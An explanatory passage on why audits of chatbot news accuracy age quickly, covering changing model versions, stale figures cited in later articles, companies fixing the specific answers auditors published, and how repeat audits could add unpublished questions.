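Chatbots change faster than most researchers can publish. The EBU finished collecting the chatbots' answers by early June 2025 and published its results in October. In August, OpenAI made the newly released GPT-5 ChatGPT's standard model, so the EBU's result for ChatGPT described an older product when it appeared. NPR took only about six weeks, from mid-July to the end of August 2026.

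Later writers can cite an audit's results long after the test. In May 2026, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cited a 57% "complete-failure rate" for ChatGPT Search in an argument about the published evidence "as of May 2026". The figure appears to come from the Tow Center's test of March 2025, 14 months earlier. That test can show that licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citations in early 2025, but it did not measure how often ChatGPT failed in May 2026 or how often it gives voters wrong information. The Tow Center's combined figure of more than 60% is easy to misuse in the same way.

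An old figure can also make a chatbot seem more accurate than it is. NewsGuard's 18% from August 2024 would have understated the following summer's rate of 35%. A newer version is usually more accurate, but each one needs testing to confirm that.

Auditors may not know which version of a chatbot they have tested, because a company may give free and paying users different models under one name, or change the model during an audit. Suzgun and colleagues used companies' interfaces for software developers, with search switched on. This let them record exact model names, but the public apps may have different instructions and settings.

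Repeating an audit would show progress more clearly, but companies can correct the specific answers that auditors publicise. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A second test with the same questions would make both products look better even if they handled every other false story as before. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, which lets others check its work but exposes it to the same problem. It could repeat some questions to measure change and add new, unpublished ones each time to test whether any improvement extends beyond the repeated questions.
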